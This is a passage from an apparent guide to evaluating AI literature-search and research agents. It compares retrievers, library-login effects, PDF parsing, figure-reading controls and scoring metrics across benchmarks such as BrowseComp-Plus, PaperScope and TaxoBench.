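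Much of the disagreement between the benchmarks therefore disappears once BM25 has suitable settings. It is less clear why BM25 did so well in *SAGE*, which reports no special tuning and whose papers average 13,376 tokens, twice the average for *BrowseComp-Plus* documents. One likely reason is that research papers vary less in length than web pages, and BM25's length setting matters only when documents differ in length. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, half the documents have fewer than about 2,000 tokens and a tenth have more than about 14,000.

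Long papers probably also hurt the embedding retrievers. Hu and colleagues had them compress up to 32,000 tokens into a single vector, which can easily obscure a detail deep in a paper. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the embedding index covers only the start of each document, where the answer usually is, while BM25 searched the whole text. The 512-token result above supports this explanation, since BM25 nearly doubled its score when it was also limited to the start of each document.

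Hu and colleagues stress query style most in explaining BM25's advantage over embedding search. Developers train many embedding retrievers on questions in ordinary language, but agents often write strings of keywords. One query from gpt-oss-20b, about a football match, was just "90+7" in quotation marks followed by "attendance 61700". When Meng and colleagues had a model rewrite such queries as questions, embedding search improved significantly. But query style can't fully explain BM25's advantage, because SearchR1-32B already writes its queries in ordinary language, and BM25 still outperformed embedding search with it on the *SAGE* puzzles.

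The puzzles themselves favour word matching. They include titles of papers that the target cites, and those titles appear word for word in the target's reference list, which is part of the text that BM25 searches. When Hu and colleagues removed the citation clues, DR Tulu's accuracy with BM25 fell by 25%, a larger drop than for any other type of clue. On the live web, the same change lowered its accuracy by only 7%.

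The text that the search tool returns also affects whether the agent can answer. In *SAGE*, the agent sees a title and an abstract, which is enough to name the paper even if BM25 matched something in its references. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the agent needs a fact from the document, and the 512-token limit may cut that fact off. Returning passages solves this because the agent reads the same text that the retriever matched.

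A builder comparing BM25 with embedding search should give both the same passages, tune their settings on questions outside the test, and include at least two styles of question. A result from one benchmark with one configuration is weak evidence of which retriever is better in general.

### What a library login changes

Users of commercial products usually can't replace the search tool, but they can control what it can access. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a university library login.

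Their benchmark comes from an earlier review that Schultz led on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Anyone, including the agents, can check whether an article contains the phrase, so this rule avoids the main weakness of a survey's reference list. Four of the five tools reported no article outside the 102.

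However, 84 of the articles mention the plume only in passing, so a low score may mean that a tool missed many minor mentions, which most researchers wouldn't mind. Only 18 articles discuss the plume in any depth, and the tools found between 4 and 12 of these.

In July and August 2026, all five tools received the same prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the 102 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. Gemini Deep Research found 16, Claude Code 15 and Claude's web interface 7. (Gemini said that it had found 35 but named only 16.) Together they found 57. These runs didn't all have the same access, so Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran the two coding agents with and without the university login, using an identical prompt:

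| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| The 62 on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

With the login, Codex and Claude Code differed by three articles in how many they found, which is far too small a difference to interpret from one run each. Codex did better on old articles and Claude Code on recent ones, but there were so few articles in each period that a second run might look different. Without the login, Codex found almost three times as many articles as Claude Code, and a buyer who saw only that result might conclude that Codex is much better at literature search.

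The login gave the agents subscriptions and also got them past sites that had blocked them, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Before login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8. A follow-up could score the free articles separately, after checking which sites block each agent.

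Other barriers remain even with a subscription. Web of Science, a subscription database, searches titles, abstracts and keywords and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar searches full texts and returned 183. The journal with the most articles in the set is *Weather*, and Wiley offers its older articles only as scanned images, so a text search can't find the phrase in them.

Comparing products on the live web therefore tests their models, search tools and access together. This is fine for a lab deciding what to buy, provided it tests the products with its own login and on its own subject, but it is poor evidence that one company's model searches better than another's.

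### How to run the test

The first step is to hold constant everything that isn't under test. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) is a good example. It keeps the agent, its harness, the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) and the random seed the same, and changes only the search tools and the instructions for using them. The number of results per search and the amount of text per result also need to stay the same, unless the builder wants to test them.

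Three less obvious settings have moved scores on *BrowseComp-Plus* by several points or more:

- **The software that runs the model.** The same open model with the same retriever scored 34.6% under an early version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 42.1% under a later one in the tests by Meng and colleagues. *AgentIR* also reports a higher score for a larger model after an update.
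- **The limit on the agent's work.** Meng and colleagues stopped agents after 100 steps and counted unfinished questions as wrong. GPT-5.2 reached the limit on 354 of the 830 questions and scored 45.1%, although it got about 79% of the others right. Hsu and colleagues instead gave each question five minutes and told the agent to answer when 70% of the time had passed. GPT-5.2 scored 70.5% there, with a different retriever and different tools.
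- **The judge.** When Hsu and colleagues had a newer model grade the saved answers from the original GPT-5 runs, the scores rose from 55.9% to 58.3% with BM25 and from 70.1% to 73.0% with embedding search.

An evaluation should log every query, the results in order, the text the agent received, the documents it opened, the papers it cited and any site that blocked it. A log of the search results alone can be misleading because the agent may not see everything the search retrieves. Hsu and colleagues had BM25 retrieve up to 1,000 documents per search and showed the agent five at first. For GPT-5.5, the full rankings contained 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the agent saw excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. For GPT-5.4, lengthening the rankings from 5 to 1,000 documents raised the share of evidence documents they contained from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the agent never saw more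 than 74.7%. A better retriever wouldn't have helped much, since the agent was already missing evidence that the search had retrieved.

High recall doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's embedding search with ordinary commands for searching files, and its accuracy on *BrowseComp-Plus* rose from 69% to 80%. Most of the gain came from making better use of the gold documents the agent reached, because it could search inside them for a name or a date, rather than from reaching more of them.

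A benchmark should report how complete individual searches were as well as average recall. Li and colleagues use three figures: the share of questions for which the agent found any gold document, the average share of gold documents it found, and the share of questions for which it found all of them. Suppose every question has four gold papers, and one agent always finds two of them while another finds all four for half the questions and none for the rest. Both have an average recall of 50%, but only the second ever finds all the papers for a question.

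| Agent | Any | Average | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two papers every time | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| All four or none | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If an answer needs all four papers, an agent that always finds two is useless, though its average recall is just as good.

A benchmark should also state how it averages recall across surveys. Suppose an agent finds 5 of the 10 papers in one survey and 9 of the 90 in another. Averaging the two percentages gives 30%, while pooling the papers gives 14%. In *TaxoBench*, o3's recall differs only slightly between the two methods (20.9% and 22.1%), but the difference grows when surveys vary more in length and difficulty.

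Evaluators should run each agent at least three times and publish the spread of its results, the length of its lists, its precision and the cost. For a test on the live web, they should also publish the dates, the subscription plan, the login and the full list of papers each agent named, so that others can check which ones it really found.

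## Measuring the use of figures, tables and formulas

An agent that has found the right paper may still not receive the number it needs. Most papers are PDFs, which record where each character and line goes on the page but usually not which column a number belongs to. Software has to convert the page into a form the model can use, and each kind of conversion can lose or change a value.

### From the PDF to the model

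| What the model receives | How the software makes it | How a value can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Page image | Turns the page into a picture | Small axis labels and decimal points blur when the picture shrinks |
| Recognised text (OCR) | Identifies the characters in the picture | The numbers survive, but the table's columns and the curves don't |
| Parsed text | Finds the parts of the page, then rebuilds tables as rows and columns and formulas as code | A merged heading shifts a column, or a formula loses a minus sign |
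| Caption | Has a vision model describe the figure | "Accuracy levels off" leaves out the value at 30,000 steps |

Current parsers record more than a page's words. The one in *DocFS* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, labels each piece of a page as text, title, figure, table or equation and records its position. An agent can use this information to check the original image when a parsed table looks wrong. *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes newer systems that parse only the pages or regions needed for a question. Two agents may therefore receive different text from the same page, which is another reason to log what each one received.

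*PaperScope* mixes these routes. An agent that opens a paper receives images and parsed text, but the search tool converts any image into recognised text and a caption. The captioning model isn't given the question, so an agent that answers from the search results without opening the paper may never receive the value it needs.

Errors in formulas and pseudocode are easy to overlook because the damaged version often still makes sense. Suppose a paper defines a loss as a − λb. With a = 2, λ = 0.5 and b = 1, the loss is 1.5, but if a parser turns the minus into a plus, the result is 2.5. In pseudocode, suppose x starts at 0, a loop adds 2 to it three times, and the line after the loop doubles it. The result is 12, but if the parser indents that last line into the loop, the result is 28. Questions with a calculated number as the answer catch both errors, and graders don't have to compare two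 ways of writing the same formula.

Parsing sometimes fails completely. *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, ran the widely used parser MinerU on 800 papers, and MinerU successfully parsed 700. A benchmark builder who drops the papers that failed is left with papers that are easier to parse than the ones scientists read.

### A weak parser can look like a weak model

*Doc-Researcher* (Dong, Huang et al., 2025) measured how much the parser matters. Its benchmark, M4DocBench, has 158 questions about 304 documents, more than half of them computer science papers. Each question comes with about 13 documents, and the evidence is spread over about seven pages in about four of them. An answer counts as correct only if it contains every fact on a checklist.

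They ran three language models in the same agent with different parsing. None of the three can read images, so in every condition except plain text recognition a separate vision model described the figures or extracted information from the pages. These are the scores on the 68 questions about research papers:

| Model | Page screenshots | Plain text recognition | Full parsing | Full parsing, with images also searchable |
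|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 52.9% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.8% | 57.4% | 67.7% | 70.6% |

The two middle columns use the same text retrievers, and each model answered six or seven more questions correctly with full parsing than with plain text recognition. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57% with plain text recognition, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 65% with full parsing. Someone comparing two products that differed in this way would probably conclude that Qwen3-32B was the better model.

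Over all 158 questions, the agents found about 60% of the relevant pages with either plain text or full parsing, so the gain must come from the text they received from those pages. Some of it may be due to longer pieces of text rather than better tables and captions. Dong and colleagues cut the plain text into pieces of 140 characters, or about 25 words, while the parsed pieces could run to 300 tokens. A longer piece is more likely to contain both a number and the words that explain it, so a fair comparison of parsers needs pieces of equal length.

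The research questions are also a limited test of figure reading. Only 30 of the 68 need an image and 20 need a table, and about 84% of the pieces of evidence are text. The other documents in M4DocBench, such as insurance brochures and market reports, rely more on tables.

A benchmark builder can distinguish parser errors from model errors by running a sample of questions with three versions of the evidence: the page image, the parser's output, and a transcription that a person has corrected. If the model succeeds only with the corrected transcription, the parser is at fault.

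### Taking the pictures away

The main control for figure questions is to run them again without the figures. If the score hardly changes, the questions don't test the use of figures. Xiong and colleagues ran this control on six systems with 100 reasoning questions from *PaperScope*, giving the systems only the recognised text.

| System | Correct with visuals | Correct without | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
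| Grok 4 | 36 | 5 | 31 |
| o3 deep research | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| WebWatcher 32B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| MiroThinker 30B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 58 |

Xiong and colleagues report an average drop of 81.7%, which is the pooled figure (58 of 71 answers lost). Grok 4 accounts for 31 of the 58 lost answers, but without it the total still falls from 35 to 8, a drop of 77%, so the pattern doesn't depend on one system.

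The drop in scores without visuals is good evidence that most of the questions require them. The question writers had instructions to take their evidence only from figures, tables and diagrams, and reviewers rejected questions that the text alone could answer. Roughly 8% of the questions were still answerable without visuals, usually because the paper also stated the value in its prose. The drop is not evidence that the systems read figures well, and Grok 4 failed 64 of the 100 questions even with every figure available.

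The drop means very little for the systems that started with three or four correct answers. MiroThinker lost 100% and Gemini 67%, but the difference between them is one question. If removing the visuals had no effect and each changed answer was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, three changed answers would all be losses one time in eight (0.5³). Under the same assumption, the chance that Grok 4 would have 31 losses and no gains is about one in two billion.

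Kimi K2's loss of nine answers is odd because the model appears to be text-only. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists a version of it, Kimi K2 Thinking, among the systems that can't see images. If the version in *PaperScope* couldn't either, it lost those answers because it no longer received captions and other text made from the figures. The images are also entries in *PaperScope*'s search index, so removing them may have made some papers harder to find. A cleaner check would give the agent the right papers at the start, once with the figures and once without.

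While writing questions, benchmark builders can also check whether each one can be answered without the images. For *CLEAR* (2026), a tool that converts PDFs for agents, one agent wrote questions that need facts from two images, and a second tried to answer them from the text. A human reviewed only the questions that the second agent failed. This produced 19 questions from 30 papers. *HakushoBench* (2026), a Japanese test of charts and tables, avoids yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer without the image.

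An answer can also be missing because a tool failed. *SciDocBench* (2026) runs the same 124 questions in four settings and scores failed or unusable responses as zero, which keeps the settings comparable. The number of failed runs in each setting should appear next to the scores so that crashes are not mistaken for failures to read.

A stricter test changes the figure instead of removing it. The benchmark builder redraws a curve so that it peaks at a different value, then asks the question again. An agent that reads the figure will report the new value, while one that answers from memory or the abstract will repeat the old one.

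### What counts as a misread value

Of the 40 Grok 4 failures that experts sorted by cause, 37.5% were misread charts or tables and 22.5% were reasoning errors. Xiong and colleagues conclude that extracting information from visuals is the main weakness. This may be right, but with only 40 cases, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points.

Each failure also has only one label, and an agent that never found the paper could not have misread it. Misreading accounts for 15 (47%) of the 32 failures in which the agent found the paper.

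The label doesn't show whether the model or the parser misread the value. Xiong and colleagues mention two typical errors, mixing up the rows and columns of complex tables and taking inaccurate coordinates from line charts. The parser can cause the first error by shifting a column before the model receives the table. Checking whether the parsed text contains the correct value in the correct place could settle this for the 15 cases in an afternoon.

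### Right paper, wrong reading

An agent can also misread a figure and still get credit. An older benchmark, *M3SciQA* (Li, Shangguan and colleagues, 2024), measured how often this happens. It has 1,452 questions about 70 papers on language processing and the works they cite. The model first reads a figure or table, for example to find which method scores highest, and uses the answer to identify the cited paper behind that method. It then answers a question about the text of that second paper. Only the first step involves a figure or table, and the 1,452 questions share 300 such steps, drawn from 62 tables and 21 figures.

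The first step is scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position at which the model ranks the right paper. GPT-4o, the best model of the time, scored 0.488, and experts scored 0.796. A score near 0.5 can mean that the right paper is typically in about second place, as Li and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's result, or that the model ranks it first half the time and near the bottom otherwise. The share of cases in which the right paper ranks first or in the top three is therefore more informative.

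They also checked GPT-4o's reading separately from its ranking:

| GPT-4o | Right paper in the top three | Right paper lower down |
|---|---|---|
| Read the figure or table correctly | 33.0% | 24.7% |
| Misread it | 19.7% | 22.7% |

The right paper was in the top three in 52.7% of cases, but in more than a third of those GPT-4o had misread the figure or table. One likely reason is that a table may compare only four or five methods, so even a wrong reading leaves few candidates. A score based only on the final ranking would count these misreadings as successes.

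The results for the second step make the models look worse than they were. The best model scored 33% and experts scored 77%, but the experts worked from the correct paper, while the models worked from the three papers GPT-4o ranked highest.

*NeuSym-RAG* (2025) later reused *M3SciQA*, but gave an agent only the title of the first paper and made it find the second one itself, which is closer to real research. *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (2025) criticises *M3SciQA* for concentrating on charts of results and leaving out diagrams of how a method works.

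### Scoring a report that uses images

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* tests whether an agent can use images in a long report. It has 140 tasks in 19 domains. Of these, 100 are research tasks with charts, tables or diagrams, and 40 are everyday tasks with screenshots or photographs. The agent receives the images with the question, then has to search the web and write a report with citations. It doesn't have to find the figure inside a paper, which makes the reading easier than in real literature work. *SciMDR* (2026) similarly criticizes tests that use isolated figures, and bases its 907 questions on whole papers instead.

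The overall score has four parts:

- writing quality (20%)
- support from the cited sources (30%)
- correct use of the images supplied with the task (20%)
- agreement between the report's text and the images it includes (30%)

The third part is a pass-or-fail check. Each task's writer records the facts visible in the images, such as names, numbers and axis labels. An LLM judge compares the report with this description and scores it from 0 to 10, with 6 or more counting as a pass. The judge is instructed to fail any report that misidentifies something or describes something that isn't there. It isn't given the images, so errors in the description carry over into the score.

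Huang and colleagues tested 28 systems, the newest of them in April 2026. The table shows five of them.

| System | Overall score | Visual check passed | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.6 | 35.0% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (no vision) | 43.7 | 19.3% | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 52.5% | 6.8 |
| Qwen 3 235B (no vision) | 36.0 | 17.1% | 45.7 |
| Qwen 3 VL 235B | 35.1 | 43.6% | 15.3 |

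Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best overall score, but GPT-5.4 does best on the visual check. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't see images, comes sixth overall, ahead of GPT-5.4. A model can do better on the visual check and still score lower overall. For example, the vision version of Qwen passes the check far more often than the other Qwen model, which adds about 5 points to its overall score, but it loses more than that elsewhere, notably on citations. The visual check is therefore a better guide than the overall score for choosing an agent to read figures.

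The four text-only systems serve as a control. They received the question and the names of the image files, and they still passed the visual check 14% to 19% of the time. The question may reveal what the image shows, and a report that says little about the image may give the judge no errors to find. GPT-4o, which can see images, passed only 10% of the time. A pass rate below about 20% is therefore not evidence that a system used the images.

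Vision also introduces errors. In the failed reports that Huang and colleagues examined, the vision model misread more details, such as small numerals, dates and table cells, than the model without vision. This is partly to be expected, since a model that can't see a table has fewer details to get wrong.

The check is too unreliable to judge a single report. When the judge scored the same Gemini reports five times each, two verdicts on one report agreed 73.3% of the time. Random verdicts with a 35% pass rate would agree about 55% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). The pass rate also depends on which model is the judge. On another fixed set of reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 38.6% and GPT-5.2 passed 26.4%, a 12-point difference that is twice GPT-5.4's lead over the next-best systems in the full results. Repeating the check would reduce the random variation. Five verdicts per report would add only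 about 11% to the number of model calls, because the check takes one of the roughly 35 calls needed to score a report.

### A worked example

Suppose a table in paper A gives its method's accuracy on a test set as 71.0%. A figure in paper B plots another method's accuracy on the same test set against the number of training examples. The question is how many examples the second method needs to match the first. The curve reaches 71.0% at 32,000 examples.

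The value read from the table must be exact, but nobody can read a curve exactly, so the final answer needs a tolerance. Suppose careful readers misread the vertical axis by at most 0.5 points and the horizontal axis by at most 1,000 examples. Near the answer, the curve rises by 0.5 points per 1,000 examples, so a vertical error of 0.5 points moves the answer by 1,000 examples. The two errors add up to at most 2,000 examples, so the builder accepts anything from 30,000 to 34,000.

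A wider tolerance would accept wrong answers. The next column of paper A's table lists 73.0%, which the curve reaches at 36,000, so a tolerance of 5,000 would accept that answer from an agent that had read the wrong column. It would also accept more random guesses. If the axis runs from 0 to 100,000, a random guess falls within 2,000 of the answer 4% of the time and within 5,000 of it 10% of the time, which matters when real systems score 3% or 4%. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small vertical error changes the answer a lot, so it is better to ask for the accuracy at a given number of examples.

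The best reference value comes from the data behind the figure. *PlotGround* (2026) links figures in 8,197 biology papers to the spreadsheets their authors deposited. When the true value is known, the tolerance only has to cover the agent's error in reading the figure, not the benchmark builder's as well.

Partial credit can show which step failed. Here each step earns one point, and the crossing counts as correct if it follows from the table value and curve the agent used, even if either was wrong.

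| What the agent did | Table value | Choice of curve | Crossing | Final answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (32,500) | 4 |
| Used the wrong column | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (36,000) | 2 |
| Followed the wrong curve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (45,000) | 2 |
| Gave only a number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (32,000) | 1 |

The second and third agents have the same total but different faults, so the builder should publish the success rate for each step as well as the total. The last agent may have done everything correctly but not shown its work. To avoid penalising that, the question should ask for the table value and the name of the curve along with the answer. The share of correct final answers should remain the main score, because a researcher can't use a wrong answer of 36,000 even if the agent read the curve well.

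The same question also works as a control if the builder does a different step for the agent in each run. One run supplies the 71.0%, another supplies only the figure, as Laurent and colleagues do in their easiest version, and a third replaces the curve with its data points. An agent that succeeds only with the data points understood the question but couldn't read the curve.

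## Measuring reasoning across several papers

To determine which of five methods gains most, an agent has to find five papers, take a value from each and compare them. A low score on such questions may result mostly from failing to find the papers. If the agent finds each paper independently with a probability of 0.8, it finds all five in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of runs. If it then answers correctly 60% of the time when it has all five, and never otherwise, its overall score is 0.33 × 0.60, or about 20%.

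An agent that always finds every paper but reasons correctly only 20% of the time would also score 20%, but it could improve only by reasoning better. For the first agent, raising the chance of finding each paper to 95% would lift the score to 46%, while raising its reasoning accuracy from 60% to 90% would lift it only to 29%.

This calculation assumes that finding one paper doesn't change the chance of finding another, which is rarely true. Papers on the same dataset tend to turn up together, and one paper's reference list may lead to the rest. If the agent found either all five papers or none, it would have the full set 80% of the time and score 48%. A benchmark builder therefore can't work out reasoning accuracy from average recall and has to measure it.

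Scoring an agent only on the papers it found favors agents that find few. In *TaxoBench*, agents group the papers they find into categories. When Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' groupings with the experts' for those papers alone, Doubao had the best agreement (58%) and o3, the best searcher, had 40%. But Doubao had a much easier task, because it had found an average of 1.7 gold papers per survey and o3 had found 11.1.

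### Handing over the papers

In the gold-paper condition, the agent doesn't have to search. If the model, questions and scoring stay the same, the gain over the ordinary run shows how much having to search lowered the agent's score.

In the ordinary runs of *PaperScope*, the 16 systems averaged 8% on the reasoning questions. Grok 4 scored 36%, and no other system scored more than 13%. Xiong and colleagues reran five of the systems with the gold papers, and once more with a web search tool instead of the local one. Each run used 100 questions.

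| System | Local search | Gold papers | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 36 | 45 | 28 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| MiroThinker 30B | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 | 0 |

When given the right papers, Grok 4 gained nine points but still got 55 questions wrong. Experts who reviewed 40 of its failures attributed 8 to search. At that rate, search would account for about 13 of its 64 original failures. If Grok 4 answered 45% of those correctly once it had the papers, it would gain about six points, which is roughly consistent with the actual gain of nine. Both methods suggest that search causes a minority of Grok 4's failures.

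Three details of the set-up could have held the gold-paper scores down:

- The agent had to call a tool to receive the papers, and several systems in *PaperScope* failed to call tools reliably. GPT-4o mini's unchanged score may mean that it couldn't use the papers or that it never received them. Putting the papers directly in the prompt avoids this.
- The tool's description promises only parsed text, whereas an agent that opens a paper in an ordinary run also gets page images. Some visual evidence may therefore have disappeared. The parsed text must have kept a good deal, probably including tables, because Grok 4 scored only 5 when it had nothing but recognised text.
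- The papers arrive all at once. If they are as long as those in *SAGE*, about 13,400 tokens each, ten of them would exceed the limit of 128,000 tokens that Xiong and colleagues set. A builder could instead put the gold papers in a folder with nothing else in it and let the agent open them one by one.

All five scores fell with web search. Xiong and colleagues think the systems couldn't reliably find the right papers and relied on their training instead. This may be true of the weaker systems, but it can't fully explain the results for Grok 4, which got 28 questions right with web search and only 5 with recognised text, even though its training was the same in both runs. It probably found usable versions of the papers online, such as web pages with the tables intact.

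### Is reasoning the main weakness?

The gold-paper run supports the claim that search isn't the main problem, at least for Grok 4. Xiong and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning is the dominant bottleneck. But the run removes only search, and the remaining errors include misread values, invented answers and text lost to the length limit as well as bad reasoning.

But in the paper's own review of failures, misread charts and tables outnumbered reasoning errors 15 to 9. If the 55 questions that Grok 4 missed when given the gold papers split the same way as the 32 reviewed failures that weren't caused by search, about 26 were misreadings and 15 were reasoning errors.

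Xiong and colleagues could reply that by "reasoning" they mean the whole process of combining evidence from text and figures, including reading them. That would make the claim true but not very useful, because a developer needs to know whether to improve the image reader or the comparison. The review covers too few cases to settle this.

A third run could separate reading errors from reasoning errors by supplying the correct values along with the papers. Suppose Grok 4 scored 36 with search, 45 with the papers, and 75 with both the papers and the values. Search would then account for 9 of the 64 lost points, reading for 30, and reasoning and the final answer for the other 25. This run would take little extra work because the question writers chose the values before they wrote the questions.

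The scores by sub-task also suggest that comparing visual evidence is difficult. Xiong and colleagues published these scores for five systems, not including Grok 4. Four of the five scored zero on comparing figures, tables and charts, and the fifth scored 10%. The best score on any reasoning sub-task was 20%, for formulas. Each sub-task has about 20 questions, so that is only four correct answers.

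### Sorting fifty papers into a tree

*TaxoBench* also has a gold-paper condition, in which Zhang and colleagues gave models the papers that experts had used in each survey, about 53 per survey, and asked them to organise these into a tree of categories. They compared each model's tree with the one published in the survey. They tested 16 configurations of mostly 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

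One of the metrics, Sem-Path, compares the headings above each paper in the two trees. Suppose the experts file a paper under five headings, from "Language models" down to "Reward models", and the model files it under three. Sem-Path matches the three headings, in order, to the most similar of the five. Each match costs 1 minus the similarity of the two headings, and each heading left over costs 1. The paper's score is

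1 / (1 + total cost)

With two headings left over, the score would be only 1/3, or 33%, even if every match were perfect. If each of the three matches adds 0.3 to the denominator, the score is 1/3.9, or 26%.

All 16 configurations scored between 28% and 30%. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues checked the metric by scoring trees whose quality they already knew:

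| Tree | Sem-Path |
|---|---|
| A separate category for every paper | 26.0% |
| One category containing every paper | 27.5% |
| Experts' headings rearranged at random in three levels | 28.1% |
| The 16 model configurations | 28.1% to 30.0% |
| Experts' tree cut to three levels, papers placed correctly | 47.3% |
| Experts' full tree, papers placed at random | 49.5% |
| Two human annotators, on 10 of the surveys | 53.9% |
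| Experts' tree compared with itself | 100% |

A tree with no organisation scores 27.5%, and the best model beats it by only 2.5 points, so the raw metric is nearly useless for comparing these models. One reason is that the models' trees have three to four levels on average, while the experts' trees average 4.9, and the experts' unmatched headings account for much of the lost score. The formula also shrinks the score differences between poor trees. Raising the cost from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score by 33 points, but raising it from 2.5 to 3 lowers it by fewer than 4.

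On Sem-Path, the experts' tree with its papers randomly shuffled also scores higher than a shallower tree with every paper in the right place. The score therefore depends more on matching headings and depth than on placing papers correctly.

Zhang and colleagues corrected for depth by cutting the experts' tree to the depth of each model's tree before comparing them. This widened the gap between the best and worst configurations from 1.9 points to 9.5. On the ten surveys that the annotators had also organised, people scored 54% and Kimi K3 scored 41%, and people did better on every survey. Their lead had been almost 25 points before the correction, so depth accounted for about half of it.

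When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 how deep to make its trees, it matched the experts' depth, but its grouping of papers got worse. Two-thirds of its lowest categories held a single paper, compared with 17% of the experts', and its agreement with the experts on which papers belong together fell from 29% to 15%.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures that agreement. It counts the pairs of papers that share a category in both trees or in neither, then corrects for chance so that random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Suppose the experts group paper A with B and C with D, while the model groups A, B and C together and leaves D alone. The two groupings agree on three of the six pairs, but random groups of the same sizes would also agree on three on average, so the ARI is 0.

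A higher ARI doesn't necessarily mean that a model has organised the papers better. On the ten surveys, the models' ARI with the experts was 36%, while the two annotators' ARI with each other was only 23%. There are evidently many reasonable ways to divide a field, so a model that moves from 30% to 36% may only have come closer to one expert's preferences.

A benchmark builder should therefore measure a floor and a ceiling for every metric before testing any agent. The floor is the score of an answer that does no useful work, and the ceiling is the score of competent people doing the same task. On Sem-Path, the floor is 27.5% and the human score is 53.9%, though the human score comes from only ten of the 72 surveys. The best model's 30.0% is about a tenth of the way from the floor to the human score, but without those two figures it could be read as almost a third of the way to a perfect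 tree.

### Scoring a table by cell or by row

The table-filling tasks in *SciExplore* require more precise organisation, because the agent has to decide which methods or studies belong in the table before filling in the details. Tang and colleagues count the correct cells and the rows in which every cell is correct. They separately count row keys, which name what each row describes.

| Agent | Row keys found | Cells correct | Whole rows correct | Tables in the required format |
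|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 30.0% | 30.1% | 18.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 29.8% | 15.6% | 7.4% | 55.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 19.9% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 77.8% |

OpenAI's agent missed 70% of the row keys, so most of its losses came before it had anything to compare. It got roughly 62% of the rows whose keys it found entirely right (18.6 / 30.0). Gemini found almost as many keys but got only about 25% of those rows right. Formatting may be part of the reason, since Gemini failed to produce the required table in 8 of the 18 tasks, so its low cell score is weak evidence that it reads papers badly.

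Cell scores can also hide how useful a table is. Suppose the reference table has ten rows, one per method, with five cells each. One agent completes four rows perfectly and omits the rest, while another fills in two correct cells in every row. Both get 40% of the cells right, but the first gets 40% of the rows right and the second gets none. A researcher could use the first table to compare four methods but would have to redo most of the second.

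Scoring by row is strict because one wrong cell makes the whole row count as wrong. A benchmark should therefore report the share of row keys the agent found, the accuracy of the cells in those rows, and the share of rows that are entirely correct. Giving the agent the row keys and source papers in a separate run would show how well it fills in a table when it doesn't have to search.

### Following a paper to its sources

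Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PaperArena*, test shorter chains of evidence. Their 784 questions come from 100 AI papers published in 2025. The agent starts with one paper and has tools for parsing it, looking up its references, searching the web, querying a database of conference papers and running code. A third of the questions are about figures and tables, and the rest are of three kinds:

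- Multi-step questions (170) need a chain of deductions, such as deriving the formula that maximises a quantity in a theorem.
- Cross-paper questions (194) need evidence from another paper, for example to calculate a method's percentage improvement over a baseline reported in a paper it cites.
- Database questions (159) need statistics about many papers, such as how fast a topic grew from one year's conference to the next.

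The table shows the results for five models, each working as a single agent.

| Model | Multi-step | Cross-paper | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.9% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.3% | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.6% | 27.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 22.4% | 31.2% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 20.1% | 28.7% | 25.6% |

(Including the figure questions, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's scores average 23%, but its published total is 30%, so one of these figures is probably wrong.)

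The best overall result was 38.8%, from a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in which a manager agent gave tasks to worker agents. It scored 18.5% on the hard questions. Three doctoral students with web search and GPT-4o scored 83.5% on a subset of 200 questions. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may well be smaller now.

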